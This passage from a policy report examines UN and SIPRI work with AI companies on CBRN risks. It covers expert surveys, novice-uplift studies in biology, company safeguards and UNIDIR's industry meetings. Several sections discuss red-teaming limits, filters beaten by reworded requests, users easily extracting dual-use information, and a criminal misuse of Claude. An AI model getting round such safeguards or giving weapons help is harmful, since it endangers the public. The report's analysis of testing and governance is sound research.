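There is slightly more evidence about curricula. Boulanin and colleagues name four universities as exceptions because they have tried to some extent to bring ethics and responsible innovation into general teaching: Umeå University, Tallinn University of Technology, New York University and Delft University of Technology. All but Delft were partners in the project's events, and three members of the advisory board teach at New York University or Umeå. One of them, Stoyanovich, teaches courses on responsible data science and co-wrote two comic series on the subject, which UNODA recommends to students. The project seems to have found its partners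 among people who were already convinced that the subject should be taught. That was a sensible way to develop good material, but the courses at these universities are therefore not evidence of the project's influence. A better test would be whether a department that had never taught the subject began to use the handbook.

There was little time for that within the project. The handbook came out after the New York workshop and only about five months before the original end date. The proposal had also warned that language could keep the material from having an effect in the Global South, and UNODA published the handbook in English.

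On 17 October 2025 UNODA asked the EU for more time because it had struggled to bring together a diverse enough group of participants, partly because people from the Global South found it increasingly difficult to get visas. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (CFSP) 2025/2539* (2025) extended the project to 31 March 2026 without extra money. UNODA was to use the extra three months to finish its work and to hold a training activity for AI and policy specialists in a Global South region that the decision does not name. This would have taken the teaching to the participants instead of asking them to travel to Europe, as the 2022 proposal had intended for the regional workshops. In June 2026, after the extension had run out, lecturers could still download the handbook from the project's website.

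## What AI companies told UNODA and SIPRI

Besides teaching students, UNODA and SIPRI held closed roundtables with AI companies and dialogues with invited experts. Ovink writes in *Responsible Innovation in Artificial Intelligence for Peace and Security* that the companies ranged from frontier developers to small firms. Boulanin and colleagues drew on all these meetings for the project's November 2025 policy report, written mainly for people who shape international AI policy. Most of the report covers disinformation, cyberattacks, drones and the economic effects of AI. CBRN weapons come up in a dispute among experts about biological weapons, the account of how companies test their models, and a few of the proposals.

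### Misuse, accidents and structural risks

Boulanin and colleagues divide AI risks into misuse, accidents and structural risks, using a scheme from a 2019 article by Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe. The students in Malmö had learned the same scheme. It sorts risks by how the harm comes about, so a single model can pose all three kinds.

Most CBRN risks from civilian AI count as misuse, which here means uses that a technology's makers did not intend and would object to. A diagram in the report includes a chatbot that tutors someone in weapon design and a biological design tool repurposed to develop pathogens. A government laboratory that trained its own model to design nerve agents would not be misusing it, because that would be the model's intended use.

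None of the cases of misuse that Boulanin and colleagues describe at length involves a CBRN weapon, perhaps because all of these cases had already happened. Someone released a fake recording of a candidate in the last days of Slovakia's 2023 election campaign. Criminals used Anthropic's model Claude to choose which data to steal and how much ransom to demand. Soldiers in Ukraine have used huge numbers of drones from DJI, a company that opposes any military use of its products.

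People can misuse almost anything, and Boulanin and colleagues give the example of Toyota pick-up trucks, which became Islamic State's favourite vehicle. They think AI is different because it lets people with less skill do sophisticated things, and on a larger scale. They say it may also create new ways to cause harm, and cite the toxic molecules that Urbina and colleagues used AI to generate.

An accident can happen because a system fails or because it works too well. The internal combustion engine, for example, was so successful that its emissions now warm the climate. Boulanin and colleagues also count the loss of human control over a superintelligent AI as this kind of accident, but add that many AI researchers find it highly implausible.

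The structural risks include shifts in the balance of power between states, mass unemployment, the loss of skills that people hand over to machines, and conflict over the minerals and water that the AI industry uses. The open release of powerful models is also a structural risk. It matters for CBRN weapons because once anyone can download a model, its developer can no longer monitor how people use it or cut off a user who asks about nerve agents.

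### The survey of experts

Boulanin and colleagues asked experts at a series of dialogues to rate their concern, from 0 to 5, about the use of AI in cyberattacks, in physical attacks and for political purposes such as surveillance and deception. The experts also said whether generative AI was "game-changing" in the digital, physical and political domains. The averages in the table are calculated from the published counts.

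| Domain | Rated 2 or lower | Rated 3 | Rated 4 | Rated 5 | Average | Called generative AI game-changing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political | 0 | 1 | 0 | 14 | 4.9 (73 ÷ 15) | 8 of 15 |
| Digital | 0 | 3 | 3 | 9 | 4.4 (66 ÷ 15) | 9 of 14 |
| Physical | 1 | 3 | 9 | 1 | 3.7 (52 ÷ 14) | 3 of 11 |

Fourteen of 15 people gave political misuse the highest rating and only one of 14 did so for physical attacks, so even with such small numbers, this group clearly worried more about political misuse. But the gap between the digital and political domains in the last column is only about one person. Also, four people who answered the political question seem to have skipped the physical one. If all four had called generative AI game-changing in the physical domain, the count would have been 7 of 15, almost the same as for politics.

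The results describe the views of participants chosen by the organisers, not AI experts in general. Boulanin and colleagues do not say how many participants were biologists or AI researchers, or when they answered the survey. UNODA's *AI experts from around the world connect for a multi-stakeholder dialogue* (2023) describes a two-day meeting with 15 invited experts in September 2023. That matches the number of people surveyed, but UNODA does not mention a survey. If the answers date from then, they predate much of the research on whether AI helps novices in biology.

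When the experts chose what should be the international community's primary concern, ten answers went to political misuse, six to cyberattacks and five to physical attacks. That makes 21 answers, although no other question received more than 15. Some experts may have picked more than one option, but Boulanin and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy.

None of the published questions asked about CBRN weapons separately. "Physical attacks" could mean a grenade dropped from a drone or an engineered virus, and an expert might be much more worried about one than the other. "Game-changing" meant that generative AI introduced new threats, while an increase in the number of people able to carry out an attack counted as "not game-changing". The main fear about chatbots is that more people could make weapons that already exist. An expert with that fear should have answered "not game-changing",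 so the low count for the physical domain is no reason to think the group dismissed that fear.

### AI researchers against biosecurity experts

When the experts discussed the results, Boulanin and colleagues noticed that each expert's field influenced how they judged AI. AI specialists stressed the new things an attacker could do. Specialists in a particular threat compared AI with earlier technologies and tended to find its net effect smaller. Boulanin and colleagues call this "familiarity bias" and see the same split in the literature on biological weapons.

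AI researchers are typically very worried that models could lower the knowledge barrier to designing, acquiring and using a biological weapon. Biosecurity experts reply that an attacker also needs a motive, money and practical skill. Past state programmes showed that biological weapons are neither easy nor cheap to produce. On this view, a model that explains the steps does not by itself change the threat much. Bajema and Zarka reached a similar conclusion from their survey of weapons specialists, as did Ludovic Righetti and Boulanin in the blog series to which Ovink also contributed. Righetti and Boulanin judged that misuse of open robotics research is probably more likely to cause harm than misuse of nuclear or biological research, because those fields take far more resources.

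Familiarity bias may explain why the two groups start with different views, but it can't be used to decide which group is right. Part of the dispute is factual, and researchers can test it, at least for harmless tasks, by giving novices a model and measuring how much of a task they complete.

### What studies of 2025 and 2026 found

The evidence on knowledge favours the AI researchers. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), an October update on AI capabilities, cites a study in which models outperformed 94 per cent of the experts tested at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), 46 experts in biosecurity and biology predicted that AI would not match top virology teams at such troubleshooting until after 2030, but later tests showed that it already had.

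Novices can use much of this knowledge, at least in tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave difficult problems to 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with access to AI models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet, and beat the experts on three of the four benchmarks with expert scores. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, who were therefore not getting the most out of them.

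The results were very different in a real laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes an eight-week study in the summer of 2025 with 153 participants, mostly undergraduates. They were randomly assigned to work with the internet alone or with the internet and the leading AI models. The five tasks modelled the work of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Participants had no instructor or written protocol, and had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

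Only 4 of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it. In the AI group, 69 per cent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 per cent in the other group, and more of the AI group reached nearly every intermediate step. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have slightly hindered people or helped them a lot. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

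The two studies used models of roughly the same generation, so the difference is probably due more to the tasks than to the models. Being able to answer questions about laboratory work is clearly not the same as being able to do it, as the biosecurity experts had said. But so few people in either group finished the core tasks that the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect.

One reason participants failed at the cloning task was that the models often gave them the wrong DNA sequences and materials. Newer models may well have closed that gap in knowledge, but a lack of manual skill would remain. Manual skill may also matter less in future. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that AI agents can now operate biological design tools and laboratory equipment for their users. It still finds substantial uncertainty about the effect on overall risk, partly because an attacker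 would need equipment and regulated materials. Neither trial could test whether anyone would want to make a weapon.

Boulanin and colleagues do not think policymakers need to wait for this dispute to end. They say that experts argued just as fiercely about the other major technologies of the last century, and that a developer can deal with one kind of risk without neglecting another. That is reasonable advice for a company deciding whether to install a filter, but less helpful for a government that can afford to test chatbots or check who is ordering synthetic DNA, but not both. The government should put chatbots first if attackers mainly lack knowledge, and DNA orders first if they mainly lack materials. Companies also need to know which obstacle is greater to decide when a model has become too dangerous to release without extra protection. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review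 from September 2026, concludes that developers and policymakers still have no clear and consistent boundaries for the riskiest capabilities.

### The safeguards that companies described

Boulanin and colleagues talked to companies including Microsoft, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Amazon, Anthropic and Boston Dynamics, which makes robots. The companies described two kinds of safeguard. One kind is part of the product's design. A chatbot developer can remove sensitive material from the training data and run an output filter, usually a second AI system, that stops harmful answers before the user sees them. A drone maker can program its drones not to fly into protected areas.

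Other measures control who uses the product and how. A company may ask users for an email address or government ID, admit only certain kinds of user, block some countries, or limit the number and size of requests. It can also monitor use for suspicious patterns. If customers break its rules, it can ban them or withhold software updates.

The companies said these measures had let them detect or quickly stop many forms of misuse, but admitted they could not foresee every trick. Output filters slow the product down and often block harmless requests because they react to particular words. For example, a filter that reacts to the name of a pathogen will block requests from doctors and vaccine researchers as well as terrorists.

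Boulanin and colleagues give no figures to support the companies' account, and companies can count only the misuse they notice. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, however, nearly 90 per cent of participants reported little difficulty in getting dual-use information from the models despite the safeguards.

Boston Dynamics has gone further than most by developing its own ways to detect when someone has armed one of its robot dogs or fired a weapon from it, or when there is gunfire nearby. In 2022 it had joined five other robot makers in pledging not to weaponise general-purpose robots, according to Axios' *Boston Dynamics pledges not to weaponize its robots* (2022). Its chief executive also called for policy to stop "bad actors" from misusing them. Makers of drug-design tools have no sign of misuse as easy to recognise as gunfire, because chemists ask about toxicity every day for good reasons.

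### The limits of red-teaming

Before they release a model, the large developers run benchmarks and red-teaming exercises. For a CBRN benchmark, they ask specialists to write questions and answers that range from undergraduate material to public facts that few people outside the field know. If the questions need classified knowledge, the developers work with a government. Benchmark results can mislead if the questions and answers were already in the model's training data. The companies told Boulanin and colleagues that they found red-teaming particularly valuable because they can repeat it as the model and its safeguards change. Microsoft uses its own staff for red-teaming, while OpenAI and Anthropic have also brought in outside experts.

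Red-teaming takes a lot of time and people, and its quality depends on the testers. When OpenAI tested GPT-4, it found that experts differed widely in creativity, motivation and ability. There are no agreed standards for red-teaming safely and well, and Boulanin and colleagues say this is particularly true for CBRN risks.

Secrecy makes it even harder to test models for weapons risks. Some testers would need a security clearance, and people who already have one through their employer may not be allowed to use what they know. Many companies' terms of use also discourage independent researchers from attacking a model to find its weaknesses, or make it practically impossible.

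Testers also wrongly predict how people will use a model. Before releasing GPT-2 and GPT-3, OpenAI looked mainly for malicious software and misleading political content. It did not expect users to generate spam for a dubious medical product or racist role-play. Companies can learn from such misuse because it is common and does limited damage, but they cannot rely on the same process for CBRN weapons, because serious attempts are likely to be rare and a single success could be a disaster.

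### Why the companies keep their tests private

Companies publish only very general information about these tests. Independent experts have asked them to say what they test, how they test it and how the results affect their decisions. At a closed meeting with Boulanin and colleagues, several company representatives cited information hazards as a reason for publishing so little.

The companies preferred to share the details with other companies through the Frontier Model Forum, a membership body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023 to work on safety research and common standards. For sharing with government agencies, the companies favoured the national AI safety and security institutes, which could provide formal reporting channels and act as centres of expertise on matters such as national security. This arrangement excludes UNODA, which is neither a company nor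 a national agency.

Information hazards are a good reason not to publish test questions or successful attacks, but a weaker reason not to say how the results affect decisions. A company could say that outside biologists tested a model for a month and that their findings led it to delay the release, without helping anyone build a weapon. The *International AI Safety Report* (January 2025) lists secrecy among the reasons why the real effect of AI on weapons remains unclear.

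### Doubts about a UN-led process

In spring 2025 Boulanin and colleagues asked representatives of the major AI companies how governments should regulate AI. The meetings took place under the Chatham House rule, which lets participants report what was said but not who said it. The companies strongly preferred light regulation by national governments. They agreed that international coordination would keep rules consistent and close loopholes, but doubted that a UN-led process or agency could be flexible and responsive enough. They also favoured voluntary pledges over binding rules.

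Academics and campaigners told Boulanin and colleagues they suspected that the companies were also protecting their profits and feared the cost of complying with international rules. AI practitioners from countries that develop and use little AI were more positive about international governance. Many saw it as the only way to correct structural risks that fall mainly on the Global South.

The companies have a point about speed, since developers have released several generations of models while talks on the Biological Weapons Convention remain unfinished. But flexibility also lets companies change their minds. Boulanin and colleagues note that people working on safety left OpenAI after the launch of ChatGPT because they thought the company was taking too little care, and that Meta and YouTube loosened some of their restrictions in 2025. They regard responsible innovation as a collective action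 problem because everyone benefits if all developers are careful, but each developer has an incentive to release its product first. They conclude that self-governance will not be enough and that governments need to set minimum standards together.

AI companies lobbied against a legal duty in the EU to evaluate whether their models could help someone develop weapons of mass destruction. Member states settled on a voluntary code of practice for meeting the obligations of the EU's AI Act. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) reports that the code directs developers of the riskiest models to assess CBRN risks by default. By January 2026 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had accepted this compromise and signed the code, but Meta had refused and no Chinese company had endorsed it.

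The political climate had also turned against the UN. According to UNODA, Chris Meserole, who directs the Frontier Model Forum, said at a UNODA and SIPRI event at the General Assembly in October 2024 that cooperation between the US government and AI companies was a sign that the industry accepted the need for regulatory limits. Three months later a new US administration revoked the executive order behind much of that cooperation. According to Bruun and colleagues, the administration told the Security Council in September 2025 that global governance of AI would stifle innovation. American companies that doubt the UN can now cite their own government's position.

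### The small firms

Large developers can hire biologists and chemists to test their models, but small and medium-sized firms, which make up most of Europe's AI industry, usually have nobody to do this. These smaller firms told Boulanin and colleagues that dual-use concerns were rarely a top priority. Like many of the students, they often lacked the vocabulary to connect their work with peace and security.

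At an online roundtable, these firms asked for a practical risk management framework and suggested checklists, self-assessments and a simple procedure for screening customers. These tools would suit a firm that sells drone software and needs to know who is buying it, but would be less useful to one that makes a protein-design model, because someone still has to know enough biology to answer the checklist's questions.

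Boulanin and colleagues do not say how many small firms took part or what they made, so we cannot tell whether any worked in biology or chemistry. The firms' answers still matter for CBRN risks, because building a specialised design tool does not take a frontier developer's budget. Most biological AI tools are open-weight, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, so anyone can download and run them. A small firm that releases an open-weight tool has to find any problems first, because it cannot withdraw copies that people have already downloaded.

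### What Boulanin and colleagues recommend

Boulanin and colleagues advise academics on teaching and peer review. They also suggest that academic leaders give credit for responsible innovation when deciding on promotions, which would require senior academics to change a system that has worked well for them.

They say companies should be more open about how they assess risks, including how far they rely on outside experts and governments. Companies should also pay for independent research on testing methods and let vetted outsiders use their models without the safety restrictions. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues shows why such access is useful. Its models ran without safety classifiers, so refusals by those filters cannot explain why the novices did so poorly. Small firms should use existing free material or ask a third party for help. Industry bodies such as the Frontier Model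 Forum could produce guidance for them and pass on lessons from fields where safety has long been critical.

Governments should pay for independent testing of AI models, help small companies, and encourage universities to teach responsible innovation. Of these, public testing would help most with CBRN risks, because a national institute can employ people with security clearances and does not profit from a model's release. Many countries cannot afford such an institute, so Boulanin and colleagues want international organisations to help states pool their expertise. They suggest that the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technologies, could coordinate this work. The ITU would have to rely on UNODA, the IAEA and others for weapons expertise.

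They also want the UN's new Independent International Scientific Panel on AI to keep peace and security permanently on its agenda. This may be awkward because, as Bruun and colleagues explain, the General Assembly limited the panel to non-military uses of AI. The panel could arguably study how a terrorist might use a commercial chatbot to plan a chemical attack, since that is misuse of a civilian product, but it would find it harder to justify studying an army that did the same.

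Boulanin and colleagues suggest that UNODA and other UN bodies form a joint working group to coordinate work on AI across the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Biological Weapons Convention, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. This is the proposal most directly relevant to CBRN weapons, but it appears in the governance chapter and not in the final list of recommendations. The idea makes sense because one general-purpose model can answer questions about nerve agents, pathogens and reactors, while the staff who serve each treaty know only their own area. Together they could work out what a good CBRN test should cover and where existing tests fall short.

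Boulanin and colleagues do not say who would pay for the group or what authority it would have. Its members would also have very unequal resources, since the OPCW and the IAEA have their own technical staff and the Biological Weapons Convention has only a four-person support unit. If the companies continue to share their test details only with one another and with national agencies, the group would depend on those agencies to pass them on.

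## UNIDIR's meetings with technology companies

UNODA and SIPRI met companies as part of a fixed-term project, while UNIDIR has set up more permanent arrangements. It started a roundtable in partnership with Microsoft in 2024, an annual conference in 2025 and a research centre in 2026. All three deal mainly with military AI, and CBRN weapons have been only a minor topic.

### The Roundtable for AI, Security and Ethics

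UNIDIR and Microsoft launched the Roundtable for AI, Security and Ethics (RAISE) in March 2024 at the Bellagio Center in Italy. On its *RAISE* page, UNIDIR calls the group a neutral and independent platform for people from industry, universities, civil society and government. Taking part does not commit anyone to a position on security or defence.

At Bellagio, the participants reviewed how AI was already used in security and defence and picked six subjects for later work. They began with military AI because governments were already working on it, according to *Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Afina and Persi Paoli, 2024). A summit in the Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) series, which the Netherlands began in 2023, was due in Seoul that September. Afina and Persi Paoli, who both work at UNIDIR, expected RAISE to move gradually to national, environmental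 and human security. They did not mention CBRN weapons among these later subjects, though "national security" could include them.

Six of the 26 people on the public membership list work for companies, two of them for Microsoft and one each for Cassi AI, Fujitsu's defence business, Hitachi America and Advai, which tests AI systems for defence customers. Three come from government ministries in Kenya, the Netherlands and Singapore. Most of the others are scholars or work for think tanks, the Red Cross or the UN.

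The group has both American and Chinese members, but neither of the listed Chinese members, Jingjie He of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences and Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University, is from a company. Vadim Kozyulin of Russia's Diplomatic Academy is also a member. Microsoft is the only frontier developer on the list. Some members have chosen not to be listed, so a Chinese company or another large developer could belong without the public knowing.

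Since Bellagio, RAISE has worked mostly through its own meetings and those of others. Members met again in person from 4 to 6 September 2024, just before the Seoul summit. At the summit, UNIDIR and Microsoft ran a session on the six subjects. In October UNIDIR presented the group to diplomats at the General Assembly's First Committee in New York.

In June 2025 three members spoke at the Internet Governance Forum, a UN meeting on internet policy. Digital Watch's *WS #123 Responsible AI in Security Governance Risks and Innovation* (2025) reports the audience's answers when UNIDIR's Yasmin Afina asked what AI meant for peace and security. They included censorship, fake news, privacy, facial recognition at borders, autonomous weapons and cyberattacks. None of the answers listed in the report is a CBRN risk. Because this was an internet policy audience, the answers are weak evidence of what worries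 weapons experts, but they show how easily a meeting on "AI and security" can pass over these weapons.

### Who pays for the meetings

South Korea and Microsoft supported RAISE at the start, according to Afina and Persi Paoli. Microsoft also co-sponsored the 2026 conference, as UNIDIR (2026) announced beforehand. The donor table in UNIDIR's *Report of the Director of the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research* (2026) lists $250,000 from Microsoft in 2025 and $30,000 in the first three months of 2026.

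Microsoft's 2025 payment was about 2 per cent of UNIDIR's $11.1 million in voluntary contributions, so the institute as a whole does not depend on the company. But Microsoft gave more that year than every permanent member of the Security Council except the United Kingdom. Its support also goes to UNIDIR's work on AI and autonomy, where its share must be larger than 2 per cent, though UNIDIR does not publish a separate budget for that work.

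Donors strongly influence what UNIDIR studies. In 2025 they tied 44 per cent of their money tightly to particular purposes and another 49 per cent to a programme, leaving 7 per cent for UNIDIR to spend as it chose. UNIDIR will hold meetings on military AI if donors want to pay for them, and a similar series on AI and biological weapons would probably need its own donor.

RAISE has had trouble finding money despite these sponsors. At the Internet Governance Forum, He named funding as one of the difficulties for such platforms.

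### What the 2024 priority list asks of companies

The six subjects that the Bellagio participants chose were:

- a shared base of knowledge;
- trust;
- the human element in the use of AI;
- data practices;
- management of an AI system over its whole life;
- destabilisation.

Afina and Persi Paoli turned them into recommendations. Most tasks under the first two headings fell to UNIDIR and states. UNIDIR was to write and maintain a lexicon showing how different countries use terms such as "autonomy" and "control", and a list of risks and harms. States were to publish how they interpret the law on military AI and find incentives for companies to follow agreed norms.

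Afina and Persi Paoli give companies lighter duties. They want companies that have the money to help pay for the research and the meetings. They want industry and governments to align their standards more closely, so that a firm does not face different rules in every country. They also say armed forces need to be able to trust the contractors who build and test a system, which in practice means a supplier should be able to show how it checked for problems.

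A developer could agree to everything on the list without changing a model. The most demanding item is a call to identify "red lines", which would cover unlawful uses and future scenarios involving artificial general intelligence. Afina and Persi Paoli add that red lines must be based on evidence and that people should guard against exaggerated fears. That is sensible, but developers hold much of the evidence on what their models can do. A red line on help with nerve agents, for example, would depend on test results that companies prefer to share only with each other and national agencies. The list would have been more useful for CBRN risks if it had included a call for companies to share some of that evidence.

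At the REAIM summit in Spain in February 2026, UNIDIR and the UN human rights office launched a Framework of Responsible Industry Behaviour for AI in the Military Domain. UNIDIR (2026) describes the framework's measures as voluntary. It addresses companies because, in UNIDIR's view, their choices about design, data, testing and later support affect how reliable a military system is and who answers for it when it fails. In June 2026 UNIDIR was still developing the text with companies and governments.

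The framework will apply to suppliers of military AI. It will not cover a company that sells a chatbot to the public, or a laboratory that gives away a protein-design model, unless the customer is a military. It would therefore not address most of the CBRN misuse that people fear from civilian AI.

### The 2025 conference

UNIDIR held its first Global Conference on AI, Security and Ethics in Geneva on 27 and 28 March 2025. More than 500 people came and another 6,000 followed online, which made it the best-attended event in the institute's history. People of 53 nationalities submitted more than 245 proposals for talks.

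UNIDIR's conference programme, *Global Conference on AI, Security and Ethics 2025* (2025), lists speakers from Google, Microsoft, Advai, Hitachi America, Volvo Cars and Comand AI, a defence software company, but none from OpenAI or Anthropic. UNIDIR published its summaries of the conference more than a year later, in June 2026. They credit many points to named speakers, so readers can see what the companies contributed.

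Paree Zarolia of Google warned against treating AI as one thing. A large language model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, while some optimisation algorithms have worked reliably for decades, so a rule that fits one will fit the other badly. Bajema and Zarka made much the same argument about AI and weapons of mass destruction.

*Benchmark II* (Afina and Mannsperger, 2026) sets out three kinds of test that Ben Fawcett of Advai described. Reliability testing checks whether a system performs as its maker claims. Robustness testing checks whether it still works when the input differs from its training data, such as when the weather changes or a battle has altered the terrain. Security testing checks whether it withstands deliberate attempts to break it. Fawcett was talking about military systems, but the distinction is also useful for weapons safeguards. For example, a chatbot might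 pass a reliability test by refusing every plain request for help with a pathogen, but fail a security test when someone rewords the request.

Other speakers discussed how militaries come to use civilian AI. Yuyin Liu of the Asia-Pacific Artificial Intelligence Association gave the example of Project Maven, in which the US Department of Defense took a commercial image-recognition algorithm and had it working on military intelligence within a month, without fundamentally redesigning it. Arnaud Valli of Comand AI pointed out that when a state adapts a commercial product this way, the developer may have no formal responsibility for the result.

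### The 2026 conference

The second conference took place on 18 and 19 June 2026, right after three days of informal UN talks on military AI in the same city. UNIDIR says it "reached over 320,000 people worldwide". Reach normally includes people who only saw a post or a clip, so comparing this figure with the 6,500 or so people who attended in person or online in 2025 would be misleading.

More companies took part in 2026 than in the first year. UNIDIR's *Global Conference on AI, Security and Ethics 2026* (2026) lists speakers from Microsoft, IBM, Cisco, Hitachi America, Advai and Dynamo AI, as well as the data company Palantir and two defence firms, Helsing of Germany and Kongsberg of Norway. Microsoft was the only frontier developer. Google did not return, and OpenAI and Anthropic were again absent. Most of the growth came from companies that supply armed forces or sell AI to other businesses.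 Neither year's programme includes a speaker from a drug company or a maker of synthetic DNA.

### How much of the programme concerned CBRN weapons

The table counts every talk, panel, interview and stage demonstration, but not opening and closing remarks, facilitators' introductions or lunchtime exhibits. A session counts as military if its title mentions the military, defence (other than cyber defence), war, the battlefield or weapons systems.

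| Conference | Sessions | Military AI in the title | CBRN weapons as the stated subject | Closest to CBRN weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 26 | 9 | 0 | A five-minute talk on lessons from the nuclear age |
| June 2026 | 38 | 12 | 0 | An interview with the head of the IAEA (40 minutes) and a panel on AI and other fields of disarmament (57 minutes) |

Session titles understate how much the meetings covered military AI and CBRN weapons. Several 2025 panels with general names, such as the one on trust, were largely about military AI, and CBRN weapons came up in sessions on other subjects. At a lunch panel in 2025, members of a commission on military AI set up by the Dutch government presented their work. According to *Benchmark I* (Afina and Mannsperger, 2026), that work covered AI in nuclear command and the worry that language models could help weapons of mass destruction spread.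 Even counting such mentions generously, CBRN weapons took up a very small part of the four days.

In a five-minute talk in 2025, Joon Baek of Columbia University discussed using nuclear experience to govern AI. He explained that nuclear activity leaves physical traces that other countries can detect without cooperation, while AI does not. A country may own powerful chips without using them for military AI, and a weapon that behaves intelligently may not contain any AI. Investigators could examine the software directly, but only if the country let them in. Baek thought chips were the easiest to monitor because they have serial numbers, come from a few manufacturers and are already subject to export controls.

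Baek's conclusion that countries must build trust before they can verify anything seems too strong. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated inspections because they distrusted each other, and the inspections helped build trust. More plausibly, rivals need at least some contact to agree on what an inspector may see, which is an argument for holding meetings like these.

### The Centre of Excellence

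On 17 June 2026, the day before the second conference, UNIDIR launched a Centre of Excellence on AI, Peace and Security, which now covers all its work on AI, including the conference. Robin Geiss, UNIDIR's director, said in *A new home for AI governance* (2026) that UNIDIR did this because many groups were working on AI governance, but in separate communities that had little contact with each other. The Centre is meant to do research, bring these communities together between the big summits, and train officials.

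CBRN weapons have a clearer place in the Centre's work than in RAISE. UNIDIR divides the Centre's subjects into military AI, global security and general questions of governance, and puts weapons of mass destruction and counter-proliferation under global security. In the launch interview, Giacomo Persi Paoli, who heads UNIDIR's technology programme, named biosecurity, proliferation and AI agents among the first research priorities.

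All eight people on the Centre's team belong to the technology programme, not to UNIDIR's separate programme on weapons of mass destruction. They can ask UNIDIR colleagues for help, and the institute's written studies show that it has the expertise. But a team without a biologist or a nuclear specialist may still tend to put off the subjects it knows least about. Geiss has also said publicly that military AI is especially urgent, and asked whether people will let machines target and kill humans.

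UNIDIR has not published a budget for the Centre. The donor table lists $1.2 million from the Foundation for the Adaptation of International Geneva in early 2026, with no stated purpose. Switzerland and Pakistan helped present the Centre to diplomats on the morning of the launch, when UNIDIR (2026) invited offers of support. The Centre's Forum is open to governments, companies, universities and civil society. An advisory council provides expert input.

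At its launch, the Centre had more plans than results. Persi Paoli promised a lexicon of AI security and guidance for countries writing national strategies on AI and defence. UNIDIR had already published a draft of the guidance. The lexicon appears to be the one that Afina and Persi Paoli had put first among their recommendations in 2024. It was still only planned nearly two years later, which may be an example of what He said about funding.

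### Arguments for and against the meetings

UNIDIR thinks it has to involve the people who build AI. Gosia Loj, then a deputy head of its technology programme, called their involvement "absolutely indispensable" from the design stage onwards (UN News, *AI's 'Oppenheimer moment'*, 2025). Private companies do most of the research and hold much of the money, so diplomats who meet without them may write rules that nobody can carry out.

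The best evidence that the meetings are useful concerns vocabulary. Xiao told the 2025 conference about unofficial talks between Chinese and American experts in which the two sides kept misunderstanding each other's terms. Chinese has a single term for both "AI safety" and "AI security", and the delegations also meant different things by "automatic" and "autonomous". Such confusion would matter in any agreement on testing models for weapons knowledge. One side might promise a "safety" test and mean a check that the model does not break down, while the other expects a check that it will not help a terrorist. A lexicon could prevent this with fairly little effort, which makes the delay more regrettable.

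It is harder to show that the meetings build trust. China's disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, joined panels at both conferences. In 2025 he called trust a scarce resource and complained that export controls looked like an attempt to hold China back. French and South Korean ambassadors sat on the same panels, but neither programme lists an American diplomat. In 2026 Xiao discussed possible US-China norms with R. David Edelman, a scholar at MIT and the Brookings Institution. Xiao and Edelman can test ideas that officials may later use, but they cannot make promises for their governments or any AI company.

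The meetings could also give early warning of risks. Michael Karimian of Microsoft argued at the Internet Governance Forum that companies are well placed to spot them early in development. Governments can also warn one another. The Dutch defence ministry told the 2025 conference that tens of thousands of its military staff had started using public chatbots not designed for sensitive information, and that it had built a version cut off from the internet in response. Other ministries probably have the same problem and can now check for it.

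Warning about CBRN weapons would be much harder in this setting. A company would have to say what a new model can do, perhaps before releasing it, and a recorded conference that anyone can watch is the wrong place for that. RAISE's smaller meetings would be better, if the right people attended.

The main weakness of these meetings is their reliance on company policy and public affairs staff. Both Microsoft members of RAISE work in "digital diplomacy", and Valli is Comand AI's head of public affairs. They can explain a company's policy and report back to colleagues, but people in these roles do not usually test models or decide whether one is ready for release. This criticism is only partly fair, because Hitachi's member works in research and development, Advai's chief executive spoke in 2025, and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory has an engineer in the group. Persi Paoli said in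 2026 that the Centre would do more with the companies that develop and deploy AI. Inviting the staff who design tests of models' weapons risks would help.

Critics can also object to RAISE's privacy, because if some members are anonymous, outsiders cannot tell whose interests influenced the priority list. But a Chinese or Russian expert may be able to speak frankly only in private, and the companies also worry about speaking openly because of their competitors. UNIDIR has partly answered this objection by opening the conference to all, putting the recordings online and naming speakers in its summaries.

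Sponsorship is more troubling because the sponsors also take part. The five people who reviewed proposals for the 2025 conference were all members of RAISE, and one of them, Karimian, also spoke there. Advai supported that conference financially or in kind and had two speakers on the programme. In 2026 it returned with a half-hour session, "Advai Model Arena", on how defence ministries evaluate and buy AI. Officials may well have learned something from it, but Advai's business is testing AI, and the audience included possible customers.

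UNIDIR replies that the reviewers acted independently of their employers and that authors alone are responsible for its publications. It also argues that its broad funding, which comes from every permanent member of the Security Council, protects its independence. The conferences give this some support, because speakers criticised technology companies. In 2025 Jibu Elias, a fellow at Mozilla, attacked Silicon Valley's habit of moving fast and breaking things, and officials from the UN human rights office told companies to check their products for harm and provide remedies to victims.

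Sponsors can still benefit without controlling what anyone says. UNIDIR's most direct request to industry is voluntary and covers only military AI, which suits companies that told UNODA and SIPRI they preferred pledges over binding rules. UNIDIR cannot make binding rules, but it could publish what each sponsor pays for and keep sponsors' employees off the panel that chooses the speakers.

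## UNIDIR's research on AI and biological, chemical and nuclear weapons

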